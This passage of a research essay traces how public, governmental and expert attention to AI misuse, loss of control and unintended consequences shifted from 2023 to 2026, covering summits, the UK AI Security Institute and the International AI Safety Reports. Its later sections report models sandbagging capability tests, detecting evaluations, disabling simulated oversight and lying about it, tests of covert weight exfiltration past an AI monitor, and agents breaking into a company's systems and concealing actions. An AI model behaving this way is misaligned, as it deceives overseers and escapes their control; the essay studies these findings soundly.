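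The overlap also doesn't show whether existing members changed their minds, as was also true of the research agendas of 2016 to 2019. Someone who joined in 2023 and wrote one post of each kind would count towards the overlap. A better test would follow only people who posted in both years and check whether their own writing had changed.

### Other ways to get the same numbers

At least one example sentence for tangible risk mentioned ChatGPT by name, in a statement about users getting around its safety rules. No post from before the release could have used the word. Afterwards, a post discussing ChatGPT for any reason, including as evidence that superintelligence was near, would have been closer to that sentence and so to the tangible category. Some of the measured shift may therefore be a change in vocabulary. The researchers could have checked this by removing product names and running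 the software again. The 40 hand-coded posts don't rule out this explanation, because the reported accuracy covers both years together.

The categories also mix who causes the harm with how soon it might arrive. A post about a future dictator seizing power with a superintelligence concerns misuse but reads like abstract risk, while a post about an existing model that deceives its testers concerns misalignment but reads like tangible risk. If members wrote more posts of the second type after ChatGPT, the study would have recorded a move towards tangible risk, the category that mostly stands for misuse, even though members were still worried about AI acting on its own. The results are better evidence that the forum turned to present-day systems than that it turned to misuse.

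Unintended consequences had no category of their own. The software had to place a post about bias, job loss or emotional dependence on a chatbot in one of the two groups, so the study can't show whether such posts became more or less common. Members who wrote about employment may well also have used tags that the study didn't cover.

A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of other events in the same year. In March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. The researchers illustrated tangible risk with a post about Llama 2, which Meta released openly in 2023. The post warned that safety training does little to prevent misuse once a developer has published the model itself. That concern might have grown without ChatGPT. The monthly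 chart also shows the rise beginning before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The researchers attributed this to monthly averaging, which may be right if the line joins a low November to a high December. But ChatGPT was available for only one day of November, so it could hardly have raised that month's average.

### Swedish opinion pages and English-language news

A similar change in Swedish newspapers makes it less likely that the LessWrong result was a quirk of one forum or one piece of software. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched Swedish opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics classed each article as being about short-term risk (a concrete problem here and now), long-term risk (a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence) or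 neither. A risk counted only if it was part of the article's main argument.

The number of articles grew markedly from January 2023. Coverage of short-term risk increased most, and coverage of long-term risk increased more modestly. Over the whole period, 31 articles were about short-term risk, 11 were about long-term risk and 32 were about neither.

| Author's affiliation | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
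|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academic together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Political | 0 | 3 | 9 |

None of the politicians, campaigners or academic computer scientists wrote about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on it. With numbers this small, one person's decision to write more or less often could change the trend. The coders also divided the articles among themselves, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed.

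The Swedish and LessWrong results match on timing but not on the type of harm. "Tangible" on LessWrong mostly meant misuse, while "short-term" in Sweden also covered job losses and unfair algorithms. One of the articles that Bruinsma and colleagues used to illustrate the Swedish category was about a malfunction, police facial recognition that racial bias in its training data had made unreliable. Together, the studies support the view that people talked more about present harms after ChatGPT, but they don't show that misuse gained attention at the expense of loss of control. The Swedish figures are also consistent with increased attention to unintended consequences.

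General news coverage offers somewhat better evidence on misuse. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed 5,846 articles that mentioned AI on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, from six months before ChatGPT's release to six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The share containing the language of danger, such as warnings, threats and crime, rose only from 37.7% to 44.8%, but the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377.

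Two annotators then read 400 of the sentences that contained such language, half from each period. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. Part of the increase came from sentences about particular uses of AI, especially fraud and abuse. But sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one annotator's count. A vague warning that AI is dangerous could refer to any of the three categories. Ryazanov and colleagues also noticed reports of chatbots harming users' mental health. They did not claim that ChatGPT had caused the changes between the two periods.

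### The trail after 2023

No large study seems to have tracked misuse, loss of control and unintended consequences separately in public discussion beyond 2023. The largest candidate, by Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, covers 371,312 newspaper articles up to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They used software to sort the language into topics such as bias, job replacement, misinformation and existential risk. These topics don't match the three categories, because existential risk could come from misuse or loss of control, and misinformation may be deliberate or accidental. Their chart of topics over time uses only the Twitter posts, so it ends less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

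*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) comes closer to comparing attention across risk categories. Malicious use ranked second among the risks in its news articles and third in the academic literature behind the AI risk repository. But a ranking at one point in time can't show whether attention to misuse was rising or falling.

Other data series cover later years but measure different things. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) tracks companies' annual reports. The share that mention AI risk of any kind rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. It doubled from 4.8% to 9.8% in 2023, in reports that companies drafted in the months after ChatGPT's release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts the types of harm in AI incidents that the media reported up to August 2026, and describes rapid growth in misuse and crime. An incident count depends partly on what journalists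 choose to cover, but it is mainly a record of events, which may not match how much people discuss each danger.

Conference papers provide the longest detailed record. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4%, or from about 35 papers a year to about 1,290, and overtook ethics. But they counted discrimination and loss of privacy as ethics, and their safety category combined misuse with loss of control, so the growth in safety could be mostly misuse, mostly loss of control or an even mixture. *Brainrot* (2026), which covers several of the same conferences, puts safety at about 12% of papers in 2025, nearly twice Silva and Oduro's figure. Its separate class for threats to cognitive and mental health, including addiction and loss of skill, accounted for 10 of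 about 18,000 papers that year.

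## Government summits and safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

Governments held their first AI safety summit eleven months after ChatGPT's release, when opinion writers were paying more attention to harms AI was already causing. The British hosts limited it to the dangers of the most capable models and left bias and job losses to other forums. Later hosts were more interested in investment, access and energy. The governments' joint declaration in February 2026 mentioned neither misuse nor loss of control, although Britain's AI institute was still studying both.

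### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Before the summit, the UK government issued a guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set two priorities: misuse, such as the use of AI in a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. Officials said they did not want to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought existing international processes, including those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, could handle them better. They also wanted to keep the meeting small, at around 100 participants.

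The programme was somewhat broader. Four of the first day's roundtables dealt with risks, and the government published the chairs' notes as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

The misuse roundtable concluded that GPT-4-class models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. A second group, which discussed unpredictable advances in capability, warned that nobody can withdraw an openly released model after finding it dangerous. Such advances can fall under any of the three categories, since a model with an unexpected skill might help a criminal, escape its operators or do damage that nobody foresaw.

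Participants at the loss-of-control roundtable judged existing systems relatively easy to control because they needed human prompting and generally failed at long-term plans. They thought that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. They suggested that governments might need to restrict some frontier development, or even pause it.

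The chair's notes from the roundtable on integration into society used stronger language about the present, describing known systems as already posing "an existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality. Participants wanted governments to clarify how existing privacy and liability rules applied to AI, and evaluators to measure a model's effects on society as well as its technical performance.

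Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. "Unintended" here describes only loss of control. Bias, privacy and fairness appear in the preceding paragraph, in a long list of issues that the signatories also called urgent. But the agenda at the end of the declaration is for "frontier AI risk", so its plans for shared evidence, safety testing and national policies cover misuse and loss of control but not bias.

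Critics had objected to this emphasis before the summit began. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) summarises a roundtable held the previous month, where participants warned that highlighting speculative long-term risks could undermine public confidence that anyone was dealing with present ones. The US vice president, Kamala Harris, made a similar argument in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether the threat is not existential for an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes civil society groups gathering at the British Library because most had not been invited to Bletchley Park. Some of the groups believed that powerful companies had taken over the idea of AI safety.

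The British argument for a division of labour was reasonable, since the summit lasted only two days and other bodies were already working on discrimination and employment. But it relied on those bodies making progress, which the summit's organisers could not guarantee.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and broadened its purpose. In a joint article described by the Korea Economic Institute, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promoted "innovation, safety, and inclusivity". The Australian government later published the summit's three agreed texts as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

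Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the declaration, which doesn't name any specific misuse or loss of control. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a much more precise statement. China signed neither text. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it had the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. The passage on oversight is the most detailed description of loss of control in any of the four summits' declarations.

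Measuring attention from summit declarations gives opposite results depending on which Seoul text is used. The leaders' declaration suggests that both dangers had dropped off the agenda within seven months of Bletchley, and the ministers' statement that governments had become more specific about them.

The ministers wanted thresholds at which severe risks would become unacceptable, and they hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. They set no such thresholds for diffuse social effects, which they addressed through policies to pursue alongside AI development. They discussed retraining workers and reducing energy use under "innovation", and digital divides under "inclusivity".

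### Paris and New Delhi

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Background material from the Élysée (2025), the French president's office, described a coalition of companies that would help Europe produce "international artificial intelligence champions" and a strategy for attracting investment. France also helped launch a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. The coalition had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

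The summit's statement, which Digital Watch republished as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), reflects these interests. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety. They promised to continue addressing risks to "information integrity", a phrase that could cover deliberate propaganda and a chatbot's unintended errors. But they did not name misuse or loss of control, or mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

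The signatories at Paris gave more attention to diffuse social effects. They wanted to avoid market concentration, narrow inequalities between countries and reduce AI's environmental harm. They backed some of this with practical measures, including a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, to track its energy use. Part of the concern about AI's effects therefore moved from severe dangers to gradual ones rather than simply fading, though the signatories often described the outcomes they hoped for, such as AI that "positively shapes the future of work", instead of the gradual dangers themselves.

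China, India and France were among the countries that signed the declaration at the 2025 Paris AI summit, but the US and Britain did not. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that neither country immediately explained why. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gave their reasons as national interests and concerns about regulation, without much detail.

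*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described India's AI Impact Summit, held a year later, as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI, and as a showcase for India's ambition to be a counterweight to the US and China. Many participants hoped the summit would help middle powers gain more influence over AI, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

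The passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) is two paragraphs long. In it, governments agreed on the importance of understanding "potential security aspects" better and supported voluntary measures led by industry. They named no kind of attacker or weapon and did not mention systems escaping human control. They discussed the labour market mainly in terms of training and energy mainly in terms of efficiency, so even the diffuse effects that had been prominent in Paris were barely presented as risks.

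Companies also made voluntary promises, including to gather evidence on jobs and real-world use of AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). This evidence might eventually help researchers detect unintended consequences, but nothing compelled the companies to keep their promises.

The embassy's list of endorsements includes 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The US, Britain, China and Russia are all on it. In the table, "Seoul" refers to the ministers' statement, and the last column only counts national governments.

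| Summit | Misuse | Loss of control | Unintended consequences | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Named, with concern about cyberattacks and biotechnology | Named as "unintended issues of control" | Bias, privacy and fairness, in a general list | 28, including the US, UK and China |
| Seoul, 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Evading oversight, with examples | Skills, energy and digital divides, outside the safety section | 27, including the US and UK |
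| Paris, 2025 | Not named | Not named | Jobs, market concentration, inequality and energy | 61 reported, including China |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Not named | Not named | Skills and energy, as needs to meet | 87, including the US, UK and China |

The New Delhi declaration omits the explicit warnings that China, the US and other countries agreed to at Bletchley in 2023. Its language may be vaguer partly because a larger group had to agree on it, but 26 of the 28 countries at Bletchley also endorsed the New Delhi text (Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list).

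The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February and circulated in Brussels, already contains the final security passage. If an earlier draft warned of misuse or loss of control, negotiators removed the warning before the summit opened.

The hosts' priorities explain the pattern better. Britain wanted a meeting about frontier safety, France wanted investment and sustainability, and India wanted wider access to AI. However, new governments had taken office in London and Washington since Bletchley, so the hosts' influence is hard to separate from changes in what participants wanted. The declarations are also only one measure of attention, and governments continued to support the expert report they had commissioned at Bletchley, which covers all three categories.

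### From safety to security in Britain

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government had created the institute in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI and test models. Kyle said Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but could not enjoy AI's benefits without reducing its risks (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

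The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, described a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which are forms of misuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The examples did not include loss of control, so a reader could easily have concluded that the government had dropped it as well.

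The release also quotes Kyle saying that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, added that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle (2025) was clearer about loss of control ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Citing the 2025 expert report, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the government must not ignore them.

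The research plan the institute published next is a better test of Kyle's claim. The plan, dated 6 May by techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, listed six areas of risk. Three were cyber misuse, criminal misuse and "dual-use science" (dangerous applications of scientific skills). The others were autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes substantial work on loss of control under "autonomous systems". Researchers had built a set of 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet without human help. They split that ability into smaller skills and tested each one, often on simulated websites and networks. In one test, a model had to complete a legitimate job while copying out a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) without another AI system noticing.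 They also planned to test whether models could slip security flaws into an AI developer's own code.

The institute then put more resources into loss of control, a danger that the announcement of its new name had left out. A day after the research agenda appeared, its alignment team published *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a plan for reducing risks from AI systems that act autonomously, could cause "egregious harm" and are not under human control. The institute also set up the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. According to the institute's *Our priority research areas*, it asked applicants how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that would not try. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) announced the first 60 projects and a total of £27 million, including contributions from partners.

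Loss of control also has its own chapter in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, next to one on societal impacts. By June 2026, the institute's list of research questions included how to oversee AI systems that are "somewhat misaligned" and how much AI systems could assist with cyberattacks. The mission statement on the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page referred to "the risks posed by advanced AI" and didn't use the word "security".

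The research agenda kept some unintended consequences and dropped others. Its "societal resilience" area covers diffuse social effects, including risks that emerge as people deploy AI widely and it interacts with the economy. "Human influence" covers deliberate manipulation, but also systems that influence people without their noticing. As Kyle had promised, bias is not one of the six areas. In this case, the change of name came with a reduction in scope, but the reduction affected bias far more than loss of control.

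The size of the reduction is harder to judge, because the research agenda covers only work the institute felt able to disclose and gives no budget for each area. If the institute had done very little on bias before 2025, as Hogarth's comment suggests, the announcement would have ruled out future work more than it ended existing research.

### A larger change in Washington

The US government announced an AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department gave the centre a partly commercial mandate, which included working with companies on voluntary standards and guarding against foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome to American technology.

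The department also told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which are again mainly misuse risks. Asking for demonstrable risks could be a sensible request for evidence, but it disadvantages dangers such as loss of control if researchers are trying to anticipate them before anyone can demonstrate them outside a laboratory.

The centre kept testing models, including foreign ones. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its staff compared them with American models on performance and cost, tested how easily attackers could hijack agents built on them, and measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Some of this work would have suited the old institute, but assessing a rival country's products for censorship and security followed from the new mandate. This suggests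 that the change in Washington went further than the one in London, though a single evaluation can't show how much work on loss of control continued out of public view.

### Should a public institute narrow its work to security?

Protecting people from attack is one of a state's basic duties, and even opponents of the British decision accepted this. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* called action on national security essential and fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". Governments also have advantages over universities and charities in this work. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, who know about threats that are not public.

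Another argument for a narrow remit is that hacking skills are much easier to test than slow effects on society. By May 2025 the AI Security Institute had more than 80 automated tests of cyber skills, and developers can use the results of such tests before they release a model. A study of employment would probably be little help in deciding whether to release a particular model next month.

But this argument doesn't justify leaving out bias. Testers can give a model thousands of pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results. That is at least as easy as testing whether a model could escape human control, which the institute still does. A better defence of the decision is that the institute chose risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and its leaders might reasonably believe that a biological attack would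 be worse than a biased hiring tool. Still, a small unfairness repeated in millions of decisions can also cause widespread harm.

Kyle also said in his defence that his department was already dealing with bias. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported solutions to discrimination, and work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. As he described them, neither would test the newest models for bias before release. The critic quoted by UKAuthority feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed, including some that the government had promised to tackle through the institute, and pointed to AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

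The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) described the UK institute's partnership with defence scientists as a sign that Britain was turning towards military and national security uses of AI. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, also warned that frontier models have their own cyber vulnerabilities, so using them in defence could create new threats to national security. An institute that works closely with the defence ministry may be well placed to find those flaws, but may find it harder to tell the ministry publicly that a system isn't safe to use.

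## The International AI Safety Reports, 2024 to 2026

Governments removed misuse and loss of control from their summit declarations but kept supporting an expert report that covers both. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has chaired every edition. His team published an interim report in May 2024, a first full report in January 2025, two short updates that autumn and a second full report in February 2026. The interim and full reports all sort the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can perform many kinds of task) into the same three groups, which makes them the closest thing to a single measure applied repeatedly.

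The editions are not fully comparable. The number of contributing experts grew from 75 to 96 and then to more than 100, the lead writers changed, and the team narrowed the report's scope in 2026.

### Where loss of control belongs

The three groups roughly follow where the harm starts. Malicious use starts with a person who intends harm, malfunctions with a system that goes wrong, and systemic risks with wide adoption across society. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) introduced malfunctions as harm that can arise even when users intend none. It included loss of control in that group because most loss-of-control scenarios are unintended.

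The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) split loss of control into passive and active forms. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop supervising them, either because the decisions are too fast or opaque to follow or because people trust the systems too much. Competition makes this worse, since a company that checks everything may fall behind one that doesn't. In the active form, a system behaves in ways that undermine control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. The report further divided the active form by whether somebody had designed or instructed the system to behave like that.

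Only active, unintentional loss of control is clearly a malfunction, since the other forms overlap with systemic risks or misuse. Bengio et al. observed that researchers had paid the most attention to this form, and devoted most of their own section to active loss of control. A footnote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the loss-of-control section to active scenarios and refers readers to the section on human autonomy for passive ones.

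### Counting the pages

The page counts below, taken from the reports' tables of contents, roughly measure the space each category received. Each section's count runs from its first page to the first page of the next section. The counts separate loss of control from malfunctions, where the reports place it, and combine the remaining malfunctions with systemic risks as unintended consequences. They exclude sections that span more than one category, such as the 2025 section on openly released models.

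| Pages (share of the three categories) | Interim report, May 2024 | First report, January 2025 | Second report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 6 (27%) | 26 (30%) | 26 (51%) |
| Loss of control | 3 (14%) | 10 (11%) | 8 (16%) |
| Unintended consequences | 13 (59%) | 51 (59%) | 17 (33%) |
| Total | 22 | 87 | 51 |

Between the two full reports, the share of space given to misuse rose from under a third to half, though its page count did not increase. Coverage of loss of control shrank by two pages, but its share also rose. Nearly all the material cut was about unintended consequences.

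The fall in the table's share for unintended consequences comes from a decision about scope. The 2026 report dropped the separate sections on bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research, which had filled 38 pages in 2025. Without those pages, the share for unintended consequences would have risen slightly, from 27% of the space in 2025 to 33% in 2026.

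Bengio's foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that, after consultation, the team chose to concentrate on "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, reasoning that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest. The team also wanted to complement a new United Nations panel with a broader remit. To support the narrower focus, the team cited the Bletchley Declaration's warning about misuse and control at the frontier. This returned the report to the scope of the first summit while the governments hosting later summits were abandoning that scope.

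The reasoning is sensible, but the 2026 report doesn't seem to apply it evenly. It kept the section on scams and fake intimate images, although it called such harms well documented. Bias was also well documented, and the 2025 report had said that no combination of techniques fully resolved it. The 2025 report had also described newly discovered, subtler forms of bias in general-purpose systems, which sounds like an emerging risk even if bias is an older problem and better models make fakes more dangerous.

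### Loss of control: from proofs to laboratory tests

In May 2024, experts broadly agreed that existing systems were too limited to pose a significant risk of loss of control. They disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve consideration.

Some of the evidence at that stage came from mathematical models of idealised agents. These suggested that many such agents would resist interference and avoid being switched off, because a system that has been switched off can't achieve its goal. Bengio and his co-writers pointed out that most of this research assumed a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over the goals their systems learn. They added that even an irreversible loss of control need not be a catastrophe, since computer viruses have spread beyond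 anyone's ability to recall them without bringing down the internet.

By January 2025, the middle group's "low-likelihood" risk had become a "modest-likelihood" one, though this may reflect an editor's word choice more than a change in anyone's estimate. The consensus about existing systems hadn't changed, but there was some new evidence. An outside organisation tested OpenAI's o1 model and reported that the model had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning achieving goals by evading human oversight. Bengio's team also wrote that systems capable of undermining control were unlikely within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule them out.

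The 2025 report uses the example of a dog to explain why testing might fail. A dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa may learn to stay off it always, or only while its owner is at home. An AI system that could tell when people were watching might learn the second lesson, and its developers would see only good behaviour. The report says the available evidence doesn't show how likely this is in practice.

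A year later, more evidence was available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that distinguish between tests and real use, an ability that researchers call situational awareness. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning during a test that the task might be a test of alignment. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then gave false accounts of what they had done.

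These results weaken the evidence about misuse as well as loss of control. If a model behaves differently under test, a reassuring score on hacking or biology is less reliable.

The 2026 report nevertheless judged that current systems showed only early signs of the relevant capabilities, well short of the level needed for loss of control. Researchers had produced the worrying behaviour in laboratories, but the models typically failed in basic ways or were caught. AI agents still lost track of long tasks, and they couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, which a system would have to do to copy itself widely. The 2025 edition had named two main factors in loss of control, capability and a tendency to use it against human control. The 2026 edition made the conditions more explicit by adding a third, a deployment that gives the system the opportunity.

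The judgement is based on research published before December 2025. It describes the systems of that year, although readers would keep citing it for much longer.

### Misuse: from "no strong evidence" to "cannot rule out"

The interim report found no strong evidence that existing systems could help anyone develop biological weapons. The few available studies did not clearly show that AI made pathogens easier to obtain than internet access alone did. In January 2025, Bengio's team reported experiments in which a model sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than human experts with internet access. One company had raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". By February 2026, several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

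"No strong evidence that it helps" and "we can't rule out that it helps" may both be true of the same model, so the change from the first to the second doesn't by itself show a steady rise in danger. Part of the change was that the burden of proof had moved towards the developers. The models had also become better at biology, so the concern had some basis. It remained hard to assess how far the practical difficulty of making a weapon still protects people, and the 2025 report noted that much of the relevant research is classified.

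The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer because it includes real attackers' use of AI. The May 2024 interim report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking. By early 2025, AI systems could handle hacking tasks of low and medium complexity and, with human help, had found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and describes criminal and state-linked groups using AI in their operations. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 report settled whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

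In late 2025 the team published two updates on matters it thought could not wait for the next annual report. In the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), Bengio highlighted new challenges in biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. The first two mainly concern misuse, and the third relates to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025) covered safeguards and risk management instead of surveying the risks again.

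### Effects on users get a section

Neither the interim report nor the first full report (2025) has a section on dependence or loss of skill, but relevant findings appear under other headings. The interim report's section on loss of control gives chatbots adjusting their stated views to match the user's as an example of systems gaming their objectives. The 2025 report's section on the labour market cites a study in which people mostly failed to retain skills once they lost access to ChatGPT.

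The 2026 report devotes seven pages to human autonomy. They cover automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output and discount evidence against it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or they had a favourable attitude to AI.

The same pages cover companion chatbots, some of which have tens of millions of users. Some studies link heavy use to greater loneliness and less contact with other people, others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and others find no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. OpenAI's data suggested that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment and 0.07% showed signs of a crisis such as psychosis or mania. The second figure is roughly 490,000 people, which implies just over a million for the first.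 The report found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. People who are already vulnerable may use chatbots more, which would link use to poor mental health even if chatbots did not cause it.

This section is the main reason unintended consequences kept a third of the space. It also shifted the category from harms that affect groups and institutions, such as discrimination and pollution, towards harms that affect individual users.

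### Criticism of the balance

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full report, objects less to the report's choice of risks than to its focus on technical ways to reduce them. The paper approaches AI through system safety, an engineering tradition that examines the people and organisations around a machine as well as the machine. It argues that reliability is related to safety but isn't the same thing. For example, a diagnostic system could perform exactly as specified and still endanger patients if the hospital had cut the staff who used to check its results.

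The report doesn't appear to have answered this paper directly. It had been open about its technical focus, and its 2025 chapter on solutions was titled "Technical approaches to risk management". In 2026, the equivalent chapter was titled "Risk management". It opened with technical and institutional challenges and ended with eight pages on how society could absorb and recover from AI-related harm. These changes partly meet the objection, whether or not the critics prompted them.

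In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, given before the launch of the 2026 report, Bengio said that the media and the public don't give issues of power the attention they deserve. His examples were companies using AI to create or preserve monopolies and politicians using it to strengthen their hold on power against opponents. The first is usually a diffuse social effect and the second is misuse, so a count by category could easily miss the subject. He was speaking as a researcher and not as chair, but the series itself also covered the subject less in 2026. The 2025 report's five pages on market concentration had no counterpart in the new edition, although a foreword by an Indian minister listed concentration of power among the subjects that edition reviewed.

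### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel. The UN (2026) released the panel's Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026 and expects a first comprehensive report in 2027.

The Preliminary Report covered much of what Bengio's other team had set aside. UN News (2026) lists the economy, the environment, human rights, democracy, culture and child safety among the report's subjects. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the report put the United States' share of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75%, and China's at 15%. Ressa summed up the findings in three points, including that "the power is concentrating".

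The UN panel used stronger language about chatbots than the February report had, linking sycophantic behaviour to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. The two reports are compatible, since the panel did not say that the behaviour caused the incidents, but a minister who read only the UN report would probably be more worried. On control, The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the panel's warning that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions.

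The panel then devoted its first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, to loss of control alone. The brief examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face that July. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief applies the term whenever people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own.

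That is a less demanding standard than the February report's, which required regaining control to be extremely costly or impossible. The runaway invoice program, which kept paying bills from a rented server after its owner revoked its access, would probably not meet the February definition but could well meet the UN's. Some of the apparent change between the two documents therefore comes from the wording, and the rest comes from the events of July. Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had warned about, a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These conditions closely match the three factors in the February report.

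The panel was more cautious than the press release's title might suggest, and did not predict a severe loss of control. Its immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

Annual reports can't keep up with events like these. A week before the brief appeared, The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* described the July break-ins but still cited the February judgement that current systems had not reached the level needed for loss of control.

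## What AI companies' safety frameworks test for, 2023 to 2026

The companies that build the most capable models decide for themselves which dangers to test for before a release, and since 2023 many have published the rules they follow. These documents, called frontier safety frameworks, are good evidence of which dangers companies focus on, because a company that lists a danger has to pay for the tests and may have to delay a product. The lists are short, and the dangers on the best-known ones are almost all forms of misuse or loss of control.

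### Promises made in advance

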